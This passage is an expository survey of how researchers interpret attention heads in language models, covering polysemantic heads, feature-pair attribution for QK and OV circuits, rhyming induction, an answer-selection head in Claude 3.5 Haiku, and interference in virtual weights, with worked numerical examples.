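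It takes little expertise to see these patterns once the texts are on the screen. But tokens that look different to a reader may not be different to the head. The matrix $W_Q$ could turn "776" and a newline into nearly the same query, and $W_K$ could do likewise with the keys. The head would then have one behaviour that happens to apply to several kinds of token. HeadVis offers a quick check for this, using the PCA plots described in the previous section. For the line-width head, it worked as follows:

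1. The tool selected the token pairs with the largest outputs.
2. It collected the query, the key and the output vector for each pair. It left out the value vector $W_V x_k$, because the output is just that vector multiplied by a fixed matrix and by the attention share.
3. It made a separate PCA plot for each of the three sets.
4. Luger and colleagues coloured the points with fixed rules about tokens. A pair counted as a year, for instance, if the key was "1", the query was a three-digit number, and the two were adjacent.

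PCA did not use the rules from the last step, yet the colours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The head therefore distinguishes the three kinds of pair both in how it matches tokens and in what it outputs. This and the token patterns made Luger and colleagues "fairly confident" that the head is polysemantic.

They use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to test them, because the plot can mislead in two ways. First, it may separate queries along directions that have no effect on attention. Suppose half of a head's queries are (5, 1), the other half are (−5, 1), and every key is (0, 2). The queries form two distant clusters, but every query has a dot product of 2 with every key, so the head's attention is the same for both clusters. Second, two behaviours may appear as one cluster because they differ only in low-variance directions that the plot leaves out.

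An early layer also calls for caution because a token's vector at that depth still mostly encodes the token itself. Newlines and three-digit numbers therefore start out far apart, and many matrices would leave them apart. The clusters show that the head doesn't merge the three kinds of token, but they are weaker evidence about how many behaviours it has. Years and long words could both be cases of "attend from a later piece of a split word to the first piece", which would leave the head with two behaviours instead of three. Newline attention would still be hard to describe that way.

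Luger and colleagues describe a more direct test, which they have not carried out. It would replace the head with three heads, each limited to one behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original output. (Whether a polysemantic head also involves superposition is a separate question, covered later.)

### The years after 1986

The description of the year behaviour was also incomplete. Everything Luger and colleagues had seen suggested that the behaviour covers all years from 1000 to 1999. This evidence included the attention patterns and the feature attributions for individual examples, which paired a feature for "the current token is 1" with one for the three-digit ending.

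They then put different years into one fixed prompt and recorded the attention from the last three digits to the "1". The attention was strong for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. They don't explain the cutoff. They describe this test for only one prompt, so the cutoff might differ with another.

The description is wrong about only thirteen years out of a thousand, but those years, 1987 to 1999, are common in modern text. Browsing did not reveal the gap because a text can reach the top of the HeadVis ranking for containing "1776", whereas "1994" does not raise a text's rank. A reader would have to notice that certain years never appear among the strong examples, and with only a few examples on the screen, their absence looks like chance. The attributions were similarly limited, since each explained a single pair of tokens in a single text and gave no rule for the pairs nobody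 had examined.

### How many heads have several behaviours?

Luger and colleagues found the line-width head without much searching and expect there are more like it. The best estimate of how common such heads are comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), who surveyed all 144 heads in GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* and judged that at least 90% are polysemantic.

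They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer. Its input was a long vector made by placing the outputs of the layer's twelve heads end to end, before the multiplication by $W_O$. Each feature's direction $d_i$ therefore consists of twelve slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

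$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If all twelve heads contributed equally, each would have a share of about 0.08. Head 7.9 (layer 7, head 9) accounted for about half of one feature in layer 7, with a share of 0.49. For every head, the researchers took the ten features with the highest shares and read the texts on which those features were active. If the ten seemed unrelated, they counted the head as polysemantic. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads.

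The researchers confirmed one case without the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. They wrote artificial prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks. This is good evidence for 10.2, but the descriptions of well over a hundred other heads still depend on a person's reading of ten features.

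That reading could be wrong in either direction. A head with ten related features may have an unrelated eleventh, so even the 14 candidates may be polysemantic. Ten features may also look unrelated because the reader has missed a general rule that connects them. For example, all of head 5.10's features tracked the topic of the surrounding text. The annotator called it polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but one could also call it a general "context" head. Another eight heads had related features with only one or two exceptions, and counting these as monosemantic would lower the estimate to about 85%.

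The researchers could interpret only about 80% of the features they sampled. The method also reveals little about behaviour that several heads share, because it picks features that depend mostly on one head, and it describes what heads write but not where they attend. The safest conclusion is that most heads in this model do more than one recognisable thing. The 90% figure is less certain because it depends on how broadly one defines a behaviour.

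GPT-2 small is also old and tiny by current standards, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for a newer model. Lin and Chanin put more than 36,000 heads online, which provides the material for one, but someone would still have to decide what each head does. Reading ten features per head would mean more than 360,000 judgements. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) proposed automating part of this work by inferring a head's operations from its weights, without using any text. Elhelo and Geva note that earlier research mostly examined heads during particular tasks.

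*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) provides some recent evidence from translation. The researchers tested whether versions of EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 translated better when a head attended almost entirely to a chosen token, such as one in the preceding sentence. Many heads helped with one kind of relation between tokens, but a few, including two in layer 18 of EuroLLM 1.7B, helped with different relations, language pairs and problems of grammar or style. The researchers call these heads "general-purpose" and think their outputs on the various tasks have something in common. If so, they may be closer to L10H7, which has one broad behaviour, than to the line-width head. The method can miss heads because changing a head can't improve a model that already gets everything right.

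### How the choice of text affects the description

All these descriptions depend on which texts the researchers read, and that choice can mislead them, as *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed. BERT is a Google model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and Bolukbasi's team looked for the sentences with the highest values on number 221. In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and described a historical event. In a collection of novels, they described people taking objects such as documents and business cards out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the number represents.

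The researchers repeated this with 25 such "neurons" and four datasets, and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also tried random directions in the space of vectors, which have no special role in the model. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. A pattern among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit stands for anything. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in any given direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so these sentences are different in each dataset.

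Attention heads are probably less prone to the second problem, because a head has its own weights and performs a specific operation on its input, whereas the BERT neurons were single entries of a sentence's vector. The first problem applies equally to heads. In a sample without fixed-width text, the line-width head's ability to measure lines would be of little use, and a reader might conclude that the head mainly joins the pieces of split words and years. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Neuronpedia's pages all use the same dataset, so testing on others would be a sensible next step.

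Choosing examples by how strongly a head acts creates a further bias, because the strongest cases tend to be the easiest to explain. For L10H7, McDougall and colleagues divided the text into a hundred groups by how much the head mattered. Copy suppression explained 88.1% of the head's effect in the top group, compared with 76.9% overall. Someone who read only the top examples would have overestimated how much copy suppression explained. HeadVis reduces this bias by showing examples from every decile, but most people will start with the top examples and many will read only those.

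Reading examples also becomes less useful deeper in the model. Kissane and colleagues found mostly simple features in the first four layers of GPT-2 small, such as single words and pairs of words. Features in the middle layers were more abstract, including some for phrases that give reasons or justifications. Luger and colleagues likewise report that attention patterns are typically harder to read in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the early ones. Earlier heads have by then added information from elsewhere in the text to each token's vector. An induction head already depends on this when it attends to a token because of the word before it, but the reader can easily see that word in the text. In a middle layer, a head may attend to a comma because of information an earlier head copied there from three paragraphs back, which the reader can't see by looking at the comma.

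## Splitting attention into feature pairs: the rhyming induction head

When the text alone doesn't explain why a head attends to a token, a HeadVis user can examine the pairs of features that contribute to the head's attention score (QK attribution) and to its output (OV attribution). Luger and colleagues used both on the rhyme-matching induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The head initially looked like an ordinary induction head because, in one text, it attended from the end of "I'm" to the token that had followed an earlier "I'm". But the strongest attention in that text came from "gleam", which hadn't occurred before. The tokenizer splits "gleam" in two, and both pieces attended to the newline after "dream". Rhyme could explain this pattern, but so could a head that simply attends to the end of some earlier line.

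### Splitting the score

Adding a remainder $r$ for whatever the sparse dictionary misses makes its reconstruction of a token's vector exact:

$$x_q = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + r_q, \qquad x_k = b + \sum_j g_j\, d_j + r_k$$

Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the activations of the features at the query and key tokens, the $d$'s are the features' directions, and $b$ is the constant, or bias. If $W_{QK}$ stands for $W_Q^T W_K$, multiplying out the dot product of query and key gives

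$$x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, d_i^T W_{QK}\, d_j + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^T W_{QK}(b + r_k) + \sum_j g_j\,(b + r_q)^T W_{QK}\, d_j + (b + r_q)^T W_{QK}(b + r_k)$$

Dividing this by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ gives the attention score. The first sum contains the feature pairs. A pair contributes a lot if both features are strongly active and the head's weights connect their directions. A pair can also contribute negatively, lowering the score. The other terms involve the bias and the remainders. With 100 active features at each token there would be 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms, so Kamath and colleagues list them in order of size.

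The bias terms can also be informative. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" text, Kamath and colleagues found that the query-side bias interacted with general name features at the key token. This suggests that those heads tend to attend to names regardless of the query token.

Many models also rescale a token's vector before a head reads it. Kamath and colleagues replace this step with a linear approximation and apply it to each feature first.

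The terms add up to the score with any dictionary, even a bad one, because the remainder includes whatever the features miss. The exact sum is therefore not evidence that the model uses these features.

### The ten-million-feature dictionary

In the crosscoder that HeadVis uses, each feature $i$ has a separate direction for the layer it reads from, $\ell_i$, and for every later one. The crosscoder reconstructs the vector at layer $\ell$ as

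$$x^{(\ell)} \approx b^{(\ell)} + \sum_{i:\ \ell_i \le \ell} f_i\, d_i^{(\ell)}$$

so the directions in an attribution have to be the ones for the layer where the head reads. The separate directions are useful because Lindsey and colleagues found, in a crosscoder for an 18-layer model, that most features' directions drift substantially between layers. The same feature, with the same label, can then appear in the attributions of heads at different depths.

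The drawback is that the crosscoder computes $f_i$ only once, at layer $\ell_i$, so the activation doesn't change if a later layer cancels the feature on a particular text. Lindsey and colleagues warned that such a crosscoder's causal account probably differs from what happens in the model. In their tests, this design also needed a dictionary three to four times as large to match crosscoders that read from every layer. But reading from every layer may help less than expected. *fmxcoders* found that each feature's activation in standard crosscoders effectively depended on only one or two layers on average.

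### Splitting the output

The vector that a head brings from one key token is $A_{qk} W_O W_V x_k$, and we can replace $x_k$ with its features as before. To see what this vector does at the query token, Kamath and colleagues measure how far it points along each feature active there in the next layer. If $h_i$ is the activation of such a feature, the term for key-token feature $j$ and output feature $i$ is

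$$A_{qk}\; g_j\, h_i\; d_i^T\, W_O W_V\, d_j$$

OV attribution treats the attention share $A_{qk}$ as a fixed number, so it shows what the head moved but not why the head attended where it did. QK attribution addresses that second question.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the query token is the end of "gleam", the key token is the newline after "dream", and each token has two active features. All the numbers below and the "rhyming poem" feature are invented. The last factor in each product is the weight $d_i^T W_{QK} d_j$ that connects the two features.

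| Query feature | With "newline after an 'ee' sound" (activation 2) | With "newline" (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "'ea' sound at line end" (activation 2) | 2 × 2 × 0.75 = 3 | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 |
| "Rhyming poem" (activation 1) | 1 × 2 × (−0.5) = −1 | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 |

The four pairs add up to 6. If the bias and remainder terms add another 2, the dot product is 8. With $d_{\text{head}} = 4$ we divide by 2, so the score is 4.

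### How the head matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues ran both attributions on the real head, from the second token of "gleam" to the newline after "dream". The table lists the four main features beside those expected from literal induction on [A][B] ... [A].

| Role | Literal induction | Rhyming head |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature | Current token is A | "-ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key feature | Token after A | Newline after an "ee" sound |
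| Key-token feature that the OV circuit reads | Current token is B | Current token is a newline |
| Output feature | Say B | Say newline |

In both columns the key feature represents what came just before the key token, which is a specific token for literal induction and a sound for the rhyming head. In both cases the OV circuit copies the token the head attends to. Luger and colleagues conclude that the inexact matching happens entirely in the QK circuit. The copied newline is also a sensible prediction, since a word that rhymes with the end of an earlier line is likely to end a line itself.

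This would explain how one head can do both literal and rhyming induction. Its QK weights can connect many pairs of features, and its OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to. This explanation also fits the shift from literal matching in early layers to looser matching in middle layers, because a head can match on a word's sound or meaning only after earlier layers have computed it.

Even a repetition that looks literal may depend on general features. When "Aunt" appears for the second time in a text about "Aunt Sally", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" as the next word. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible attended to the earlier "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as following "Aunt". Most of those earlier heads' attention score came from a "first name" feature at "Sally" and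 a feature for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." at the token before it.

Luger and colleagues found other induction heads that match translations, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and items in the same position in two lists. It is less clear that the OV circuit copies literally in all of these heads. A newline can be copied literally because it has no translation, but a head that matches an English word with its French equivalent and then copies the next token exactly will often promote a word in the wrong language.

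*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) offers one way around this by distinguishing heads that copy single tokens from "concept" heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. Disabling each group in turn showed that the concept heads were vital for inexact copying based on word meaning, while the token heads were important for exact copying. If the cross-language heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku work like concept heads, their OV circuits copy a meaning, and another part of the model has to determine the word.

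### Rival keys

QK attribution explains an attention score, but not the share of attention that the softmax produces from it. For example, suppose the invented poem also has a line ending in "night". The newline after that line has the same "newline" feature and the same bias and remainder terms, but no "ee" feature. Then suppose we add a line ending in "stream", whose newline has the "ee" feature at activation 4.

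| Newline after | Pairs with the "ee" feature | Pairs with "newline" | Bias and remainder | Score | Share without "stream" | Share with "stream" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dream" | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| "night" | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| "stream" | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | – | 0.67 |

Adding "stream" cuts the share of "dream" by two thirds but doesn't change the attribution for "dream". Ranking the features by attribution can also mislead. If we add up each key feature's terms for "dream", "newline" comes first with 4 and the "ee" feature second with 2. But all three keys get the same 4 from "newline", so only the "ee" feature makes the head attend to some of them more than others.

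Which of the three the head attends to would hardly affect its output, since the OV circuit copies a newline from each. Competition from a different kind of position, such as an attention sink at the first token, would matter more. The "newline" feature could then determine whether the head attends to one of the three instead.

The user can run the attribution on several keys and compare the results, but has to think of the right keys. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score than B. They have studied only one pair of tokens at a time, so they would have missed any such rule.

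For the same reason, the sign of a score means little by itself. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) computed the scores that pairs of features would produce in each head. The totals were positive in the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, but negative in almost every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's heads still attend normally, because only the differences between keys' scores affect the shares.

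### Position, remainders and labels

In models with rotary positional embeddings (RoPE), the dot product becomes $x_q^T W_Q^T R_{q-k} W_K\, x_k$, where the rotation $R_{q-k}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. This still splits into feature pairs, but the weight between two features now changes with distance, and no separate term measures how much position contributes to the score. Position matters when, for example, several titles come before "Sally" and the head that marks the name should attend to the nearest one. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position in such cases for later work.

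The remainder terms are the part of the score that the dictionary does not explain. A head reads only a small part of a token's vector, so an error that is small for the whole vector can be large for that head. Kamath and colleagues also tried dictionaries for the attention layers themselves, but the errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the results, so the researchers chose dictionaries of the residual stream. Even with these, errors hid some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

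The features' labels are also uncertain. "Gleam" and "dream" end in the same letters as well as the same sound, so this example doesn't show whether the head matches spelling or sound. Testing a line that ends in "theme" would help distinguish them, since "theme" has the same vowel sound as "gleam" but a different spelling.

Features that matter for attention may also be harder to label than most, so it would be risky to assume that the top features in an attribution will usually be easy to name. In the two Gemma 2 models, Liu and Deng classed about a quarter of features as clearly tied to a group of related output tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "ice". These features tended to be less involved in attention than the rest. The proportion depends on the thresholds chosen. The test is also narrow, since a feature for a newline after an "ee" sound could fail it and still have a clear meaning.

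### Contrastive covariances

Two other methods from February 2026 explain scores without a sparse dictionary. Lee and colleagues start from a property that they suspect a head of matching, such as the category of an item in a list. They collect queries $q$ and keys $k$ from many prompts, sort the pairs by whether the property matches, and subtract one average from the other:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^T \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^T \mid \text{no match}\,]$$

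If the two groups are otherwise equal, only the effect of the property remains. A singular value decomposition then splits $\Delta C$ into a sum of rank-1 pieces, each linking one query direction to one key direction. The rank of the property is the number of pieces needed to reproduce nearly all of $\Delta C$.

Lee and colleagues first checked the method on small heads they had trained to match two known properties. It recovered the right ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few, the properties overlapped and the method failed to separate them.

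The researchers studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, had rank 1. They also used prompts that place nine objects in nine boxes and ask which box holds one of them. Some heads found the box partly by its place in the order, which had rank 2 or 3, and partly by the object's identity, which usually had rank 9 or 10. These two properties did not fully explain the scores.

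An attribution for a single pair of tokens can't measure rank. If we applied this method to a rhyming head, we could learn how many dimensions it uses for sound. But we would have to suspect rhyme already to sort the pairs, whereas QK attribution can reveal the sound features without anyone looking for them.

### ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced ACC++, an improved version of a method called attention-causal communication. It deals directly with rival keys. The starting point is a singular value decomposition of the head's own weights:

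$$W_{QK} = \sum_m \sigma_m\, u_m v_m^T$$

Each $u_m$ is a direction that the head reads at the query token, $v_m$ is its partner at the key token, and $\sigma_m$ is the strength of the connection. The method then has three steps:

1. Write the token's vector as the sum of what the embedding and every earlier head and MLP layer added to it.
2. Combine each of these contributions with each direction to get a list of candidate "signals".
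3. Rank the signals by their effect on the attention share, then remove them one at a time, starting with the largest, until the share falls below a threshold.

The explanation consists of the signals the method removes. The method recomputes the softmax after each removal, so a signal counts only if it favours one key over the others. In the invented poem, removing the "newline" feature from all three keys would leave the attention shares unchanged, while removing the "ee" feature would make them equal.

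ACC++ also handles RoPE. Franco and colleagues move the rotation from the weights into the token vectors, so each head needs only one decomposition for all distances between tokens.

The researchers traced the signals back through three small models on several tasks, including the one in which John and Mary visit a shop. For that task in Gemma 2 2B, ACC++ included 87 components on average, compared with 688 for the older method, counting a component separately at each token. The researchers then had a language model describe each signal and tested whether the description picked out the texts where the signal was strong. The descriptions did better than chance, which is a weak standard, for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and only 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models.

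The signals also showed that a head can attend to the right name for different reasons, which the attention pattern alone would not reveal. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 copies the name of the person who receives something. When that name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head relies on a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the name comes first, it relies on more general signals about sentence structure.

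ACC++ assumes that the directions $u_m$ and $v_m$ correspond to meaningful features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), which shares two researchers with the ACC++ paper, provides evidence that they often do. Franco and colleagues list other weaknesses, including a threshold that they set by a rule of thumb. ACC++ also can't trace what led an MLP layer to write a signal, so the trace stops wherever an MLP layer produced the information that the head reads.

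## Reading the weights between features: the answer-selection head

An attribution explains one pair of tokens in one text, so it can't show by itself whether a head follows the same rule everywhere. Luger and colleagues had this problem with a middle-layer head of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic researchers knew from multiple-choice questions, so they looked at the head's weights, which are the same for every text.

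Kamath and colleagues studied how the model answers "In what year did World War II end?" when the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. A "correct answer" feature is active at "1945". At the end of the prompt, a fairly small group of heads attends to "1945", partly because this feature matches a query feature that indicates the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The OV circuit then copies the label "B". Changing the strength of the "correct answer" feature on the options changed the model's answer.

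None of the head's top examples in HeadVis were multiple-choice questions. This did not surprise Luger and colleagues, since such questions are a small part of ordinary text and a model is unlikely to use a whole head for them. But the attention patterns on the top examples gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing instead. PCA plots had separated the line-width head's three behaviours, but for this head the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. The head could have one behaviour, or several that PCA fails to separate.

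### One template, different features

Luger and colleagues ran both attributions on a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification function and a dialogue between two speakers. Each time, the OV circuit copied content stored at the token the head attended to. The QK circuit matched a key feature for content the model had marked as relevant with a query feature indicating that the model was about to produce that content. This head seems to find the token to copy using a judgement already made by earlier layers, whereas an induction head finds it by what came before it. Luger and colleagues suggest that the head helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying which entity is about to come up, and that choosing an answer is one case of this.

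However, the features were different in each text. The query feature for answering a multiple-choice question, for instance, is never active together with the key feature from the sentiment example. The attributions therefore fit two accounts of the head. If it has one general rule, its weights should connect all nine pairs of the three query features and three key features. If it has three separate rules that happen to look alike, its weights should connect only the three matching pairs. The head would behave the same on ordinary text in either case, because the features in the other six pairs never occur together.

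### Comparing features through the head's weights

The weights can provide information about those six pairs. The weight $d_i^T W_{QK}\, d_j$, which connects query feature $i$ and key feature $j$ in an attribution, equals $(W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K d_j)$. Researchers call this a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it separately. It can be computed from the features' directions and the head's matrices, whether or not any text activates both features.

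Luger and colleagues used these weights to find out which key features the head treats alike:

1. They multiplied the direction of the "correct answer" feature, $d_c$, by $W_K$. The result is what this feature adds to a token's key.
2. They did the same with the other features in the dictionary.
3. They computed the cosine similarity between each result and the one for "correct answer":

$$\text{similarity}(c, j) = \frac{(W_K d_c)\cdot(W_K d_j)}{\lVert W_K d_c\rVert\,\lVert W_K d_j\rVert}$$

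4. They ranked the features by this similarity and looked at what the top ones stood for.

If the similarity is 1, then $W_K d_j$ is a positive multiple of $W_K d_c$, and so is every virtual weight that involves feature $j$. Any query that draws the head towards one feature also draws it towards the other. In the following invented example, the residual stream has three dimensions and the head has two, with

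$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Key feature | Direction | After $W_K$ | Similarity to "correct answer" before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct answer" | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| "Sentiment label" | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.89 |
| "French word" | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 |

The three features have nothing in common in the residual stream. But a query of (3, 0) has a dot product of 6 with both "correct answer" and "sentiment label", and 0 with "French word".

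The real head showed the same pattern. After projection, the features closest to "correct answer" were other features for relevant content, which were active in contexts well beyond multiple-choice questions. In the residual stream, these features were nearly orthogonal to "correct answer" (their similarity was close to 0). They are therefore not near-copies of one feature in the dictionary, because near-copies would have been similar before the projection. The query side gave the same result.

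Luger and colleagues then applied the analysis to the line-width head, starting from a feature for years. All the top features were about years, even though the head also handles long words and newlines, so the behaviours seem to be separate in its weights.

The comparison also shows a weakness of the test: a list can only contain features that the head treats like the starting feature. Someone who saw only the list for the years feature would have had no hint that the line-width head does anything else. The list for "correct answer" would likewise miss an unrelated second behaviour. The result is therefore good evidence that answering multiple-choice questions belongs to something broader, but weaker evidence that this broader behaviour is all the head does. To show that, one would have to repeat the test from many starting features, taken from across the head's sample texts.

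A ranking also has top features even when none of the matches is meaningful. If ten million directions were chosen at random in a space of 128 dimensions, the closest one to any given direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.44. But features that match by chance should have unrelated meanings, so the evidence is how well the meanings of the top features fit together. A person has to judge that fit, and "relevant content" is broad enough to describe many features.

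### One behaviour or several?

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they "aren't fully convinced". They examined only a handful of examples and did not survey the head systematically. They also lack a description of what the head does that is precise enough to test. With one, they or another model could check every example in the dataset and notice the exceptions.

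It is easy to write a testable description of literal induction. The claim that "the head attends to relevant content" is much harder to disprove, because a reader can nearly always find some reason why the token that the model copied from was relevant. A better description would have to predict which tokens the head ignores. Even then, the head could be hard to understand because its single behaviour may have a high rank, as Luger and colleagues suspect.

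One finding from Kamath and colleagues' earlier study favours a general rule. Part of the attention to "correct answer" came from the query-side bias, which is the same on every text. The heads therefore have a constant tendency to attend to correct answers, which a multiple-choice question only strengthens.

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* describes a similar case in Llama-70B, where a group of heads picks out the items in a list that meet some criterion. The researchers took these heads' queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit, for example, and inserted them into a prompt with a different list that asked for a vehicle. In 86% of cases, the model then chose the fruit from the second list. The heads were selected using categories of objects, but they worked almost as well for people's professions (84%), less well for nationalities (50%), and hardly ever for rhymes (4%).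 So one set of heads can apply a very general rule. The failure on rhymes shows a limit to that rule, and the description "relevant content" does not yet have such a limit.

These heads mattered much less when the question came before the list, as it does in the World War II example. In that case, the model seemed to mark each matching item as it read the list, then look for the mark at the end of the prompt. To test this, the researchers took the internal vectors of one item from a prompt in which it was the right answer to a different question. They inserted these vectors into the new prompt and made sure that no other item carried a mark. When they also replaced the early- or middle-layer vectors at the end of the prompt with those from a third question, the model consistently chose the marked item, which answered neither the new prompt's question nor the third one. The model apparently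 used the mark regardless of which question had produced it. The answer-selection head would need this kind of general mark, but the experiment doesn't show which heads read the mark, and all its questions were about categories of objects.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that marks on the options can't fully explain how a model answers multiple-choice questions. If the question is which hand wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't determine whether the first option is right until it has read the second. And if the question comes after the options, the model can't mark the right one while reading them, because information only flows from earlier tokens to later ones. The post reports three combinations of a Llama 3 model and a question type with at least 90% accuracy whether the question came before or after the options. In each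 combination, nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the answer in both orders.

This result seems to conflict with the list study, where the method depended on the order. Both could hold if the same late heads write the answer in either case while different earlier heads find it. The post measures only direct contributions to the output, and acknowledges that the same heads could use a "correct answer" feature when there is one. The objection still suggests a simple test for the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is to put the question last. If the head still selects the answer, then "marked as relevant" is at best an incomplete description of what it attends to.

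### Connections that the model never uses

The virtual weights may be misleading because features overlap in superposition, so some weights connect unrelated features. For example, suppose a model has to pass five features through a two-dimensional space. If it spaces them evenly, like the corners of a pentagon, each has a similarity of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. Ideally, all these similarities would be 0. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied such unintended connections in very small artificial networks. When they trained two of these networks from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version of the network, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so size alone was not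 enough to tell them apart.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) looks for interference in a transformer trained on real text, with one layer, four heads and 2.9 million parameters. The paper describes the model in terms of tokens, positions, 4,096 transcoder features and the scores for possible next tokens. The connections between these make up about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters.

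They scored the weights in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction error (its loss) when they remove the weight, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. This is close to what one really wants to know, but it takes an enormous amount of text to measure, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Effectiveness is cheaper. It estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that raises or lowers the score of next token $j$, it is

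$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is how active the source of the connection is, $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. The formula shows how a large weight can be useless. Suppose $s$ is 1. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045, whereas a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 has one of 0.105, more than 200 times as much.

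Large weights turned out to be useful in some cases and nonsensical in others:

| Source | Where its largest weights point | Do they help? |
|---|---|---|
| The token "IN" | "utions" | No, "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text |
| A feature for Chinese text | The Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters | Yes |
| A feature for word endings in European languages, especially French | Tokens in Arabic script | No |

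The largest weight from "IN" favours "utions", but the model can still complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E" because other parts of the model outweigh it. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness put "T" and "E" at the top in place of "utions". Across the whole model, Turner and colleagues could delete the least effective 70% of the virtual weights while raising the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Deleting the smallest weights instead did much more damage. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the range.

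Weights in the QK circuits were generally less effective than those that act directly on the output, but otherwise behaved similarly. Their effectiveness depends on the softmax and on what the head copies, so a weight that only shifts attention between two tokens from which the head would copy the same content has zero effectiveness.

Virtual weights can still provide evidence about attention. Liu and Deng used weights alone to pick out features that, as queries, should concentrate a head's attention on a few key features. They then removed each feature on the text where it was most active, and did the same with a comparison feature active at the same token. In at least 93% of pairs, removing the chosen feature affected the predicted head's attention more than removing the comparison feature did. This check is more systematic than the one Luger and colleagues made, but it tests whether a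 feature matters to a head's attention, not whether the head treats two key features as the same.

The interference study raises the possibility that the answer-selection head merged the different marks because that saved space, without the model ever needing a general rule. The query feature for multiple-choice questions and the key feature for sentiment never occur together, so the virtual weight between them has no effect on ordinary text, and training put no pressure on it to be large or small. Turner and colleagues would class this weight as interference however large it is. They recall that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku also went unused across millions of tokens.

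Pure interference should produce odd neighbours, such as Arabic script for a French feature, but the features nearest to "correct answer" were not odd in this way. That favours Luger and colleagues' guess. A blind test would make the evidence stronger. One could mix the top features with randomly chosen ones and ask a reader to pick out those about relevant content.

Scoring the head's weights by effectiveness would help less. With ten million features there are up to 100 trillion pairs for a single head, and Turner and colleagues say their measures do not scale well to large models. Some scores take less compute and give more weight to features that are often active together, but using them would discard the six mixed pairs, the only ones on which the two accounts of the head differ. A researcher could instead write a text that combines two of the contexts, such as a multiple-choice question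 inside a sentiment classification task, and see which of the marked tokens the head attends to.

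## Testing a guess with controlled prompts: the head that suppresses related pairs

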